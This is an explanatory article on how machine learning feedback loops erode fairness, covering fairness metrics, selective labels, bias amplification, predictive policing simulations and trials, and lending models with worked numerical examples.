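# Feedback loops and the erosion of fairness in machine learning, from predictive policing to training on model-generated data

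## What is measured, and how a model's output gets back into its data

A machine learning model learns from examples, which usually pair an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, with a label giving the right answer, such as "nurse" or "repaid". Developers train a model on many such pairs, put it to use, and later train a successor on newer data. A feedback loop arises when the first model has influenced the newer data, so that its successor learns partly from the world and partly from its predecessor. Fairness researchers study how such loops affect differences between groups of people, such as whether women or speakers with a foreign accent fare worse relative to everyone else with each retraining.

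*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a photo tagger that a company trains on public photos and the tags people typed for them. Some users then let the tagger label their new photos and post the results online, while others keep typing their own tags. Later the company collects photos again and retrains the tagger. If the first tagger often mistook female doctors for nurses, its mistakes are now in the training set, with nothing to distinguish them from tags that people wrote. A round is one pass through this cycle of deploying a model, collecting data it has influenced, and training the next model. In the formal version, the first data set has only human labels. Each round then keeps the old data and adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* examples labeled by the latest model. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began to watermark the output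 of their translation system because they feared training on it.

### Three gaps and a share

Whether a loop erodes fairness depends on how fairness is measured, and common measures can give sharply conflicting results. The invented numbers below describe a lender with 100 applicants from each of two groups. They include who would repay, which no real lender knows in advance.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
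|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 | |
| Would repay, and get a loan | 54 | 32 | |
| Would default | 40 | 60 | |
| Would default, and get a loan | 16 | 6 | |
| Approval rate | 70% | 38% | 32 points |
| True positive rate (approved share of repayers) | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| False positive rate (approved share of defaulters) | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

Three fairness measures give different gaps for the same 200 decisions. The demographic parity gap is the difference in approval rates, regardless of who would repay, and it is 32 points. The equal opportunity gap compares approval rates only among people who would repay, and it is 10 points. The equalized odds gap is the larger of two differences, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates, and it is 30 points.

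Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity as conditions that a model either meets or fails. The versions measured in percentage points follow *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Fairlearn, a widely used software library. The 2016 paper raises two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender that perfectly predicted repayment would approve 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, and so would show a demographic parity gap of 20 points without making a mistake. Second, a lender can close the gap by choosing carelessly in one group. If it approves 50 applicants who will repay from group A and 50 at random from group B, the approval rates match, but only about half of group B's repayers get a loan, against 83% of group A's.

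Demographic parity still has the large advantage of needing no labels. The other two measures depend on an accurate record of who deserved what, and Fairlearn warns that the original labels may be of little use where history has biased them. A feedback loop makes this problem worse because it may corrupt the labels used to measure fairness. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of image classifiers, each on labels from the one before. A classifier looked almost perfectly accurate and fair when measured against its predecessor's labels, but both accuracy and fairness had declined when measured against the original data.

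None of the three gaps depends on how many people from each group are in the data. If half of group B stops applying, and those who remain have the same mix of repayers and defaulters as before, the lender approves 16 of 20 repayers and 3 of 30 defaulters in that group. Every rate and gap in the table stays the same, but group B falls from half of the applicants to a third.

When a group makes up a smaller share of the training data, the model can later become less accurate for that group. Standard training minimises the average error over all examples, so each group influences the model in proportion to its share. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences for models that grade school science answers. High-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up less than 1% of the paper's data. The models learned what a good answer looks like almost entirely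 from other pupils' work, and tended to mark down good answers in less familiar English.

### Routes back into the data

Lending decisions are one route by which a model's output affects its later data, because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Outcomes observed only for the people or places a decision selected are called selective labels, a term that goes back to Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017). *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records could be used to check the model where it was stricter than the human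 loan officers, but not where it was more lenient, because the officers had refused those loans.

A retrained model can learn from wrong approvals, which appear in the data as defaults, but not from wrong refusals, which leave no repayment record.

Selective labels also distort the measurement of fairness. The lender in the table approved 54 applicants in group A and 32 in group B who repaid. It doesn't know that 6 applicants it rejected in group A and 8 in group B would also have repaid, so its own data give a true positive rate of 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that an equal opportunity gap computed only on accepted people is always zero, whatever the real gap is.

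A model can also drive people away. Some non-native speakers stop using a speech recogniser that works poorly for them, so the new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even less well for those who left. The people who stay can change too. For example, a default lowers a borrower's credit score, which the next lender's model then uses.

The photo tagger is an example of another route, in which the model itself writes the labels. With selective labels, the recorded outcomes are true but incomplete, because a lender has no outcomes for the people it refuses. The tagger's data includes every photo, but some of the labels are false.

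Finally, a model may produce the whole example, as when generated pictures or text end up in the next training set. Repeated training on such material can first eliminate rare content and then destroy quality, which is called model collapse. In practice, it is hard to say what counts as generated content. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) points out that much online writing now goes through several rounds of drafting and editing by people and AI together.

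*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the most systematic map of these routes. It draws on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that evolve over time, and divides automated decision-making into stages. A person with certain qualities enters the process, and the system observes some features that stand in for those qualities. A model then makes a prediction, which leads to a decision. Finally, an outcome becomes known and joins the training data. The paper distinguishes five feedback loops according to which stage the decision affects.

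| Route | Loop in the scheme of Pagan and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective labels | ML model loop | Refused applicants leave no repayment record |
| People who leave | Sampling loop | Non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser |
| People who change | Individual loop | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| | Feature loop | A default lowers a credit score |
| | Outcome loop | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
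| Labels written by a model | ML model loop, broadly read | A tagger's tags return as training labels |
| Generated content | ML model loop, broadly read | Generated pictures return as training pictures |

The scheme by Pagan and colleagues distinguishes more finely than the list of routes above between the ways people react to a model. It puts a student who studies harder because of a college's admission rule in the individual loop, because the student has changed, and one who only drills for the entrance test in the feature loop, because only the measurement has changed. Pagan and colleagues call both reactions adversarial, since the applicant acts to win a better decision. They also tie the loops to different kinds of bias. The individual loop can create real inequality between groups, while the feature and outcome loops can make the data a less accurate description of people who have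 stayed the same.

The scheme is coarser about what enters the training set. Its ML model loop covers any case in which a decision alters the training data, but all its examples are of selective labels, where employers learn only about the people they hired or police record crime only where they patrol. Model-written labels and generated content fit the definition but have no separate loop. This is unsurprising, since the scheme dates from 2023 and concerns systems that make decisions about people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, still uses it. Under the heading "model-induced distribution shift", Wyllie and colleagues instead separate predictions that become labels, outputs that become inputs, and badly served groups that leave, though their table has no separate row for selective labels.

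### Less fair than the data, or less fair every round

A model can be less fair than the data it learned from. This is usually called bias amplification, and Wang and colleagues measure it by subtracting the gap in the training data from the gap in the model's predictions. In the lending table, the groups differ by 20 points in how many people would repay and by 32 points in how many get a loan, so the model adds 12 points. Wang and colleagues also show where such an increase comes from. In this example, 10 of the 12 points come from group A having more wrong approvals than group B (16 against 6), and the other two come from group B having more wrong refusals than group A (8 against 6).

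*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known case of bias amplification. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photos of people cooking, but 16% in the trained model's descriptions of new photos. This happens because, when a picture is ambiguous, a model trained to make few errors does best by guessing whatever is more common. Across 212 activities, the bias grew by 5 points on average, but fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

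Later work has found that bias amplification depends on the task and on how a trained model is used. In the controlled experiments of *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), it appeared mainly where the model could recognise a person's group more easily than what it had to predict. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the settings used to produce images from already trained generators could push the bias above or below the level in the data. Training a generator on data that shows women in each profession at the rate in US labour statistics is not enough to make its images match that rate, and *Position* (2026) lists the right mix of training data as an open problem.

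All of this concerns a single step from data to model. The cooking experiment did not include training a second model on descriptions in which 16% of the cooks were men, so it cannot show what a second round would do. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) starts from evidence that language models exaggerate the biases in their training text. It adds hiring experiments in which people largely copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased system, and concludes that biases "compound across generations". Each link in this argument is plausible, but whether biases compound depends on how much of a model's output returns to the training data and on what else enters with it.

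A few invented series make the point. The numbers are demographic parity gaps, in points.

| What happens each round | Starting data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reproduces the gap in its data; all new labels come from the last model | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Model adds 10 points; all labels come from people | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Model adds 10 points; half the labels come from people, half from the last model | 20 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
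| Model multiplies the gap by 1.5; all new labels come from the last model | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 |

In the top row, the gap is large but constant, even though no human labels are added after the start. The model is faithful, meaning that its outputs show about the same bias as its training data. In the second row, the model is less fair than its data in every round, but the gap never grows after the first round. Mixing in the model's own labels, as in the third row, makes the gap grow, but more and more slowly, and it never passes 40. In the bottom row, the gap starts small enough to pass most audits but is above 30 by the seventh round.

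Real loops are more complicated than multiplication by 1.5, and some of them narrow a gap. Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately in a recommender system with two groups of users. In the feature loop, both groups were equally interested in an item, but the system began by underrating the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks corrected this error completely. In the outcome loop, a recommendation itself made a click more likely, and the system counted those clicks as evidence of interest. It settled into a stable but unfair state in which it overrated one group's interest by about 0.2 and underrated the other's by the same amount.

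Their sampling loop created an imbalance between groups that was not in the starting data. Users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The second group, which was less interested in the item on average, began with 504 of 1,000 users and ended with 89.

A model can also pass on unfairness already in its data without adding to it. Bias amplification is measured relative to the data, as the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains, so eliminating it only brings the model back to the data's level of bias. If group B's lower repayment rate in the lending table were the result of years of worse loan terms, a perfectly accurate lender would perpetuate the effects of those terms even though its bias amplification would be zero.

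In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied the data behind COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. They separated the racial bias already in the data from the bias that common models add, and found both. The study covers a single step, with no retraining. They report that common fairness constraints can reduce both biases. But the arrest records are a poor basis for judging the corrected model, because they show whom the police arrested, and there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes. A model that departs from those records may look less accurate without being any worse at predicting crime.

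## Predictive policing: learning only from where police are sent, 2016 onward

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that a police department can decide where to patrol. PredPol, one of the first companies to sell it in the United States, divided cities into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and forecast a crime rate for each box from the type, place and time of past crimes. The method comes from earthquake research. Every recorded crime raises the forecast for its box, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, and the effect then fades. The forecast for a box at time t is

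λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over past crimes there, at times tᵢ. Each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. Officers receive a map of the highest-ranked boxes for their shift.

A crime can enter police records when a resident reports it or an officer comes across it. Officers come across crimes only where the department sends them, so the crimes they discover are selective labels, like loan repayments. If more patrols in a neighbourhood lead to more recorded crime there, the forecast rises and the department sends even more patrols.

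### A simulation of drug policing in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this possibility on drug crime in Oakland, California. No city has a complete record of its crimes, so they compared police records with an estimate of where drug users lived. They based the estimate on a 2011 national health survey and a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even and mostly followed population density, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where residents were largely non-white and on low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

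Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all these groups. That disparity came from the arrest records, without any feedback. To add feedback, they ran the year again and increased the observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The extra crimes went into the data for later forecasts, and the algorithm increasingly predicted that most of the city's crime would occur in the areas it was already targeting.

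The 20% is an assumption, and the feedback follows from it. HRDAG, Lum and Isaac's research group, explains in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. A department that started with a representative record would still end up with an unrepresentative one if its patrols found extra crime wherever they went. The Oakland case is also hypothetical, because Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that the city's police turned the software down.

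### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) worked out mathematically where such a loop leads. Its model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the corresponding area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that A gets the next patrol.

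The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model's assumptions favor the software, since the officer finds crime at its true rate and treats both areas alike, so any distortion must come from the feedback loop.

Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas, so that each should get half of the patrols. The share of red balls does settle down in the long run, but the level is a matter of chance. It is a random draw from the distribution Beta(n_r, n_b), where n_r and n_b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The probability of ending at a share x is proportional to

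x^(n_r − 1) · (1 − x)^(n_b − 1)

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the long-run share of patrols sent to the red area averages 60% and usually ends within about five points of that. The crime rate affects only how fast the urn fills, not how patrols are split, so the system never detects that the two areas have the same rate. On average, the loop preserves an old imbalance without widening it, although the imbalance may grow or shrink in any one city.

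The outcome changes completely if the rates differ even slightly. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With equal numbers of balls, the next new ball is red (A) with probability 10/(10 + 11), or 47.6%. This is less than the current 50%, so the share of red balls tends to fall. At 40%, the next new ball is red only 37.7% of the time. The chance that a new ball is red is always lower than the share of red balls in the urn, so that share tends toward zero. In the long run all patrols go to B, although almost half of the crime is in A.

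"In the long run" can mean a very long time. If balls never leave the urn, the number of red balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number of black ones. Starting from equal numbers, the black balls have to multiply about 2,000-fold before they outnumber the red ones two to one. The process is much faster when the crime rates are further apart, or when the system discards old crime data, so that recent patrols account for more of what remains. PredPol used a limited window of past data, which Ensign and colleagues imitated by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They took the starting counts and drug-use estimates from Lum and Isaac's data for the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. Within 1,000 simulated days, the simulation was sending practically all patrols to the area with more drug use, which should have received 56.7% of them.

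### Adding crimes that residents report

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports pull the urn back towards the true rates. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers crime in each area, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report it. The weights w_d and w_r, which add up to 1, set how much each source counts. The share of patrols going to A settles at the point where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the urn. If B has the higher rate of discovered crime, that point is

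x = ν − √(ν² − w_r r_A / Δ)

where Δ = w_d (d_B − d_A) and ν = ½ + w_r (r_A + r_B) / (2Δ).

Suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 20% in B, with accurate discoveries and reports and equal weights of 0.5. Then Δ is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and ν is 0.5 + 0.15/0.10 = 2. The fraction under the root is 0.05/0.05 = 1, so x = 2 − √3 ≈ 0.268. Area A has a third of the crime but gets 26.8% of the patrols.

The same formula gives very different results for other weights.

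| Weight on crimes that police discover | Long-run share of patrols to A (true share of crime 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 26.8% |
| 90% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 0% |

As Ensign and colleagues stress, reports from residents weaken the runaway effect but cannot remove it, although at a weight of 10% the remaining error is less than one point. Whether the loop matters in practice therefore depends heavily on the type of crime. Police discover most drug possession themselves but usually hear about burglaries from the victims.

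### Correcting the data

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that changes only the data the forecasting software receives. When the officer discovers a crime, a second ball is drawn from the urn, and the crime is recorded only if this ball differs in colour from the first. If 90% of the balls are red, a crime discovered in A has a 10% chance of being recorded, and one discovered in B has a 90% chance.

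To see why this works, let a be the share of red balls and b the share of black ones. A red ball joins the urn with probability a × λ_A × b, because the officer must go to A, find a crime there, and then draw a black ball. For a black ball the probability is b × λ_B × a. Both contain the product ab, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however the patrols are divided, and the urn gradually approaches the correct proportion. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. The filter applies only to crimes that officers discover, because reports from residents don't depend on patrols.

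In the Oakland tests, the corrected urn approached the true shares, even for a pair of areas that started with 609 and 7 recorded incidents, where the first should have received only 61% of patrols. Ensign and colleagues then simulated a year of PredPol 300 times. Without the filter, its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not approach the true ratio. Adding the filter made them fluctuate around that ratio, though they were still very noisy.

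The correction works only if every area has some chance of being patrolled. The simulated department met this condition because it chose between areas at random, in proportion to their forecasts. If a department patrols only the top-ranked boxes, the correction cannot account for undiscovered crimes in the others. The correction also assumes that discoveries and reports follow the true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail otherwise.

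### The Los Angeles trial

Companies that sell these systems reject the assumptions behind both simulations, and *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) sets out their objections. PredPol says it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, say their data come from victims' reports. The companies also expect patrols to deter crime. If they do, a patrolled area records fewer crimes, its forecast falls and the patrols move elsewhere, which is the opposite of a runaway loop.

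A field experiment in Pittsburgh supports both objections for serious violence. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) says the experiment targeted serious violence because reports of it depend less on police presence than reports of other crimes do, while drug arrests can easily create a feedback loop. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot spot patrols, so the patrols could have added very little to arrest records.

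The main evidence on arrests by ethnic group comes from Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomized trial that ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol whenever they had time. The source of the map, either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, was chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which it was. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The table gives each group's share of all arrests of black, Latino and white people.

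| Division | Map used | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 11.5% | 68.9% | 19.6% |
| | Algorithm | 10.8% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 14.9% | 57.4% | 27.6% |
| | Algorithm | 14.9% | 57.5% | 27.6% |
| Southwest | Analyst | 66.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% |
| | Algorithm | 67.3% | 30.0% | 2.7% |

The differences are small and consistent with chance (p = 0.70). Total arrests in each division did not change significantly either. But arrests inside the patrolled boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes, for example from 102 to 208 in Southwest. Reported crime was also much higher in the algorithm's boxes. Relative to reported crime, arrests fell in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions.

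This is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not cause a large, immediate change in who was arrested across a division. The evidence is weaker for arrests inside the boxes, because the analysts' maps led to only 169 of them across all three divisions. The trial also cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with, since the algorithm and the analysts might have been equally biased. Its data do not include stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, as they disclose in the published paper.

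The design is particularly unsuited to detecting a feedback loop. Each division switched at random between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. Crimes that a patrol added to the records on one day could influence both kinds of map on later days. A loop that slowly distorted the records would therefore affect both sides of the comparison, and the difference between them could stay at zero.

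### Victims who do not report

Using only victims' reports keeps officers' discoveries out of the data but does not make it accurate. Akpinar and colleagues tested this with figures from Bogotá, Colombia, where a survey asked about 10,000 people whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who reported ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime, with victims reporting at these rates. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes alone, and each day selected the 50 grid cells with the highest forecasts as hot spots.

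In Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported crimes, the model predicted on average about a fifth of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% reported, it predicted 26% too many. On average, a cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model predicted a hot spot there. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the errors come more from the data than from the choice of model.

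Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate only partly worked. It gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong cells, because it scales every cell in a district by the same factor regardless of where the unreported crimes took place. To find out where they took place, a city would need a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas.

These errors occur in both rich and poor districts. Usaquén, one of the wealthiest districts in Bogotá, has a low reporting rate, and so does Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums and a rate of 17%. Black victims are also not always less likely to report crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by one black person on another, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings.

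The police also decide which reports to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes research in Kensington, where police were more likely to record complaints from middle-class residents than from white working-class residents.

The Bogotá simulation keeps reporting rates fixed and assumes patrols do not affect crime, so it has no feedback, and the large gap it shows need not grow. A loop could arise if policing changed people's willingness to report crime. Akpinar and colleagues point to Milwaukee, where residents of black neighbourhoods reported far less crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed black man. A model trained on such reports would underestimate crime in those neighbourhoods, and police using it would send fewer patrols there.

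Unreported crime remains hard to measure. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. The comparison can identify areas that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't estimate how much crime goes unreported.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The most informative field study, *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), examines what happens inside the boxes. It covers an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol and sent patrols to the 24 highest-ranked boxes in each district. In November 2019 the department added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in its daytime forecasts, which moved some of the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with boxes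 of similar risk that they were never shown.

Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that crime moved to neighbouring boxes. They also widened racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, the disparity grew because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, it seems to have grown because officers arrested more black people, though this evidence is only suggestive. The Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing boxes and had no group of similar boxes without patrols, so these results don't contradict it.

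Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the forecast. The forecasts in this jurisdiction used serious offences such as robbery and car theft, which patrols reduced, so the feedback should tend to move patrols away from areas they had covered. Traffic incidents were not among the inputs, so extra traffic arrests could harm black residents without raising the next forecast or creating a feedback loop. If the department added traffic incidents to its data, those arrests could start such a loop.

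The newest work relies mainly on simulation. In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, Barman and Barman (2026) used a simulation to measure racial disparities, which they describe as poorly quantified. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's method with traditional hot spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is dense. They used real crime records from Baltimore and simulated 300 days under eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, so two officers detected 75% of crimes and three 87.5%.

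Both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five of the eight settings, but the gap grew over time in four. Patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight. The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. When PredPol learned from aggravated assaults, patrols drifted towards black neighbourhoods, and when it learned from all crimes, they drifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings.

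In some runs the racial gap shrank, but the improvement might not have lasted. Patrols had at first favoured one group's neighbourhoods and were shifting towards the other's, so the gap might have reached zero and then grown in the opposite direction. The simulation also treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and leaves out deterrence. It shows how the methods react to feedback under these conditions, but it is a poor guide to which Baltimore neighbourhoods get too many patrols.

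The Markup (2021) was the first to independently analyse PredPol's actual forecasts, using more than seven million predictions from 2018 to 2021 that Gizmodo had found exposed online. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, summarises the analysis as finding that predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not mainly white. This pattern shows who bears the burden of the patrols, but measuring how much of the difference comes from feedback would require the true crime rates.

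Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. The British study, however, lists a knife crime prediction model at West Midlands Police as deployed, and Canadian police services still use predictive tools. Butt (2026) notes that Canada has no formal, transparent, government-led audits of these tools' effects on racial discrimination.

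## Lending: decisions that change the people they judge, 2018 onward

Most of the policing simulations treated crime rates as fixed, so feedback distorted only the records. A loan can also change the borrower. Someone who repays builds a credit history and may qualify for more credit, while someone who defaults can end up worse off than before. A lender's decisions therefore affect how likely future applicants are to repay, as well as what the lender knows about them. Economists had studied a similar problem in hiring long before machine learning researchers began studying it in lending in 2018.

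### Beliefs that make themselves true

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models employers who fill good jobs from two groups of equally able workers. Each worker decides whether to train, which costs some workers more than others. The employer sees only the worker's group and the result of an imperfect test. If employers expect few members of a group to be trained, they demand a better test result from that group. Training then leads to a good job less often, so fewer members train, which confirms the employers' expectation.

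Some invented numbers show how two groups can end up in different positions. Trained workers clearly pass the test 40% of the time, and untrained workers clearly fail it 80% of the time. All other results are unclear. An untrained worker in a good job costs the employer three times what a trained one earns it, so the employer wants to be at least 75% sure that a worker is trained before offering a good job. Training costs vary among workers so that the percentage who train equals the number of points by which training raises their chance of a good job. If it raises the chance by 40 points, for example, 40% train.

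| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share the employer believes is trained | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is trained | 92% | 67% |
| Does the employer accept unclear results? | Yes | No |
| Chance of a good job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of a good job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Share who decide to train | 80% | 40% |

Both beliefs are accurate, although the groups started with the same abilities and costs. The employer gives good jobs to 84% of group A and 16% of group B.

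Suppose a quota requires equal rates and group B is a tenth of the workforce. Turning away good workers from group A would be expensive, so the employer keeps A's rate at 84%. To match it, the employer accepts everyone in group B with an unclear result and two thirds of those who clearly failed. An untrained member of group B now has a 73% chance of a good job, and training adds only 27 points to that chance. Fewer people in group B train as a result, so the employer has to accept even more who failed, and the trained share of the group settles at 20%, half of what it was before the quota.

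A milder rule works better in this example. If the rule only required employers to accept unclear results from group B, training would add 80 points, 80% of the group would train, and employers would keep accepting unclear results after the rule ended. Coate and Loury showed that affirmative action can remove a stereotype or make it permanently accurate, depending on how it changes the reward for becoming qualified.

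### The effect of one round of loans

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what fairness rules do to a disadvantaged group's credit scores. Their lender approves everyone above a cut-off score, which may differ between groups. Scores rise when borrowers repay, fall when they default and stay the same after a refusal. If a repayment adds 75 points and a default takes away 150, a borrower with repayment probability ρ can expect a change of

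75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

The expected change in a borrower's score is positive only if ρ, the probability of repayment, is above 67%. A lender that earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default can expect a profit of 5ρ − 4, which is positive only if ρ is above 80%. On average, a loan to someone whose ρ is between 67% and 80% raises the borrower's score but loses the lender money.

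The table applies these formulas to an invented group B of 100 people. They fall into five bands of 20, with repayment probabilities of 90%, 75%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the lender approves the safest applicants first.

| Approval rate | Repayment probability of the last person approved | Change in the group's average score | Lender's profit | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 | 10 | Profit maximum |
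| 40% | 75% | +14.25 | 5 | Improvement |
| 60% | 60% | +11.25 | −15 | Improvement |
| 70% | 40% | +5.25 | −35 | Relative harm |
| 80% | 40% | −0.75 | −55 | Active harm |
| 90% | 20% | −11.25 | −85 | Active harm |

Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's average score against its approval rate and call the graph the outcome curve. It rises to a single peak and then falls, because each further loan goes to a riskier borrower. A policy causes relative harm if the group gains less than it would from a lender that only maximised profit, and active harm if the group's average score falls. Relative harm can come from approving too few people as well as too many.

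The effect of demographic parity on group B depends on what share of group A the lender approves. If group A is large and the lender approves 50% of it, matching that rate raises group B's average score by 12.75 points, slightly more than the profit-maximising policy does. If the lender approves 90% of group A, matching the rate lowers group B's average by 11.25 points. Such a drop is more likely when group B is small, because the lender then has little reason to lower its approval rate for group A.

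Individual outcomes differ widely from the average. Raising the approval rate from 20% to 90% adds 70 loans per 100 applicants, of which about 37 are repaid and 33 end in default. More than half of the new borrowers improve their scores, but a default lowers a score by twice as much as a repayment raises it.

Equal opportunity can also cause active harm, and it can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30% of group B have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance, while 60% of group A have a 95% chance and the rest have a 60% chance. A profit-maximising lender approves only the borrowers with a 95% chance. It therefore approves 30% of group B and 60% of group A, but this includes 80% of the people in B who would repay and only 70% of those in A. The lender would approve fewer people in group B to equalise these true positive rates.

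Maximising profit never causes active harm in this model, provided the lender needs a higher repayment probability to break even than the borrower does. That assumption may fail for a lender that profits from loans damaging to its customers' finances. Even when both groups improve, the gap between them can grow, because a group with more approved borrowers usually gains more.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with repayment rates for black and white consumers. They assumed the same score changes of +75 and −150 points as above. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of black consumers. When a default cost ten times that profit, it did not, because a more cautious lender approves fewer white applicants and so needs to approve fewer black applicants to match the rate.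 Neither equal opportunity nor profit maximisation caused active harm in either case. The results use real score distributions but depend heavily on the assumed size of the score changes.

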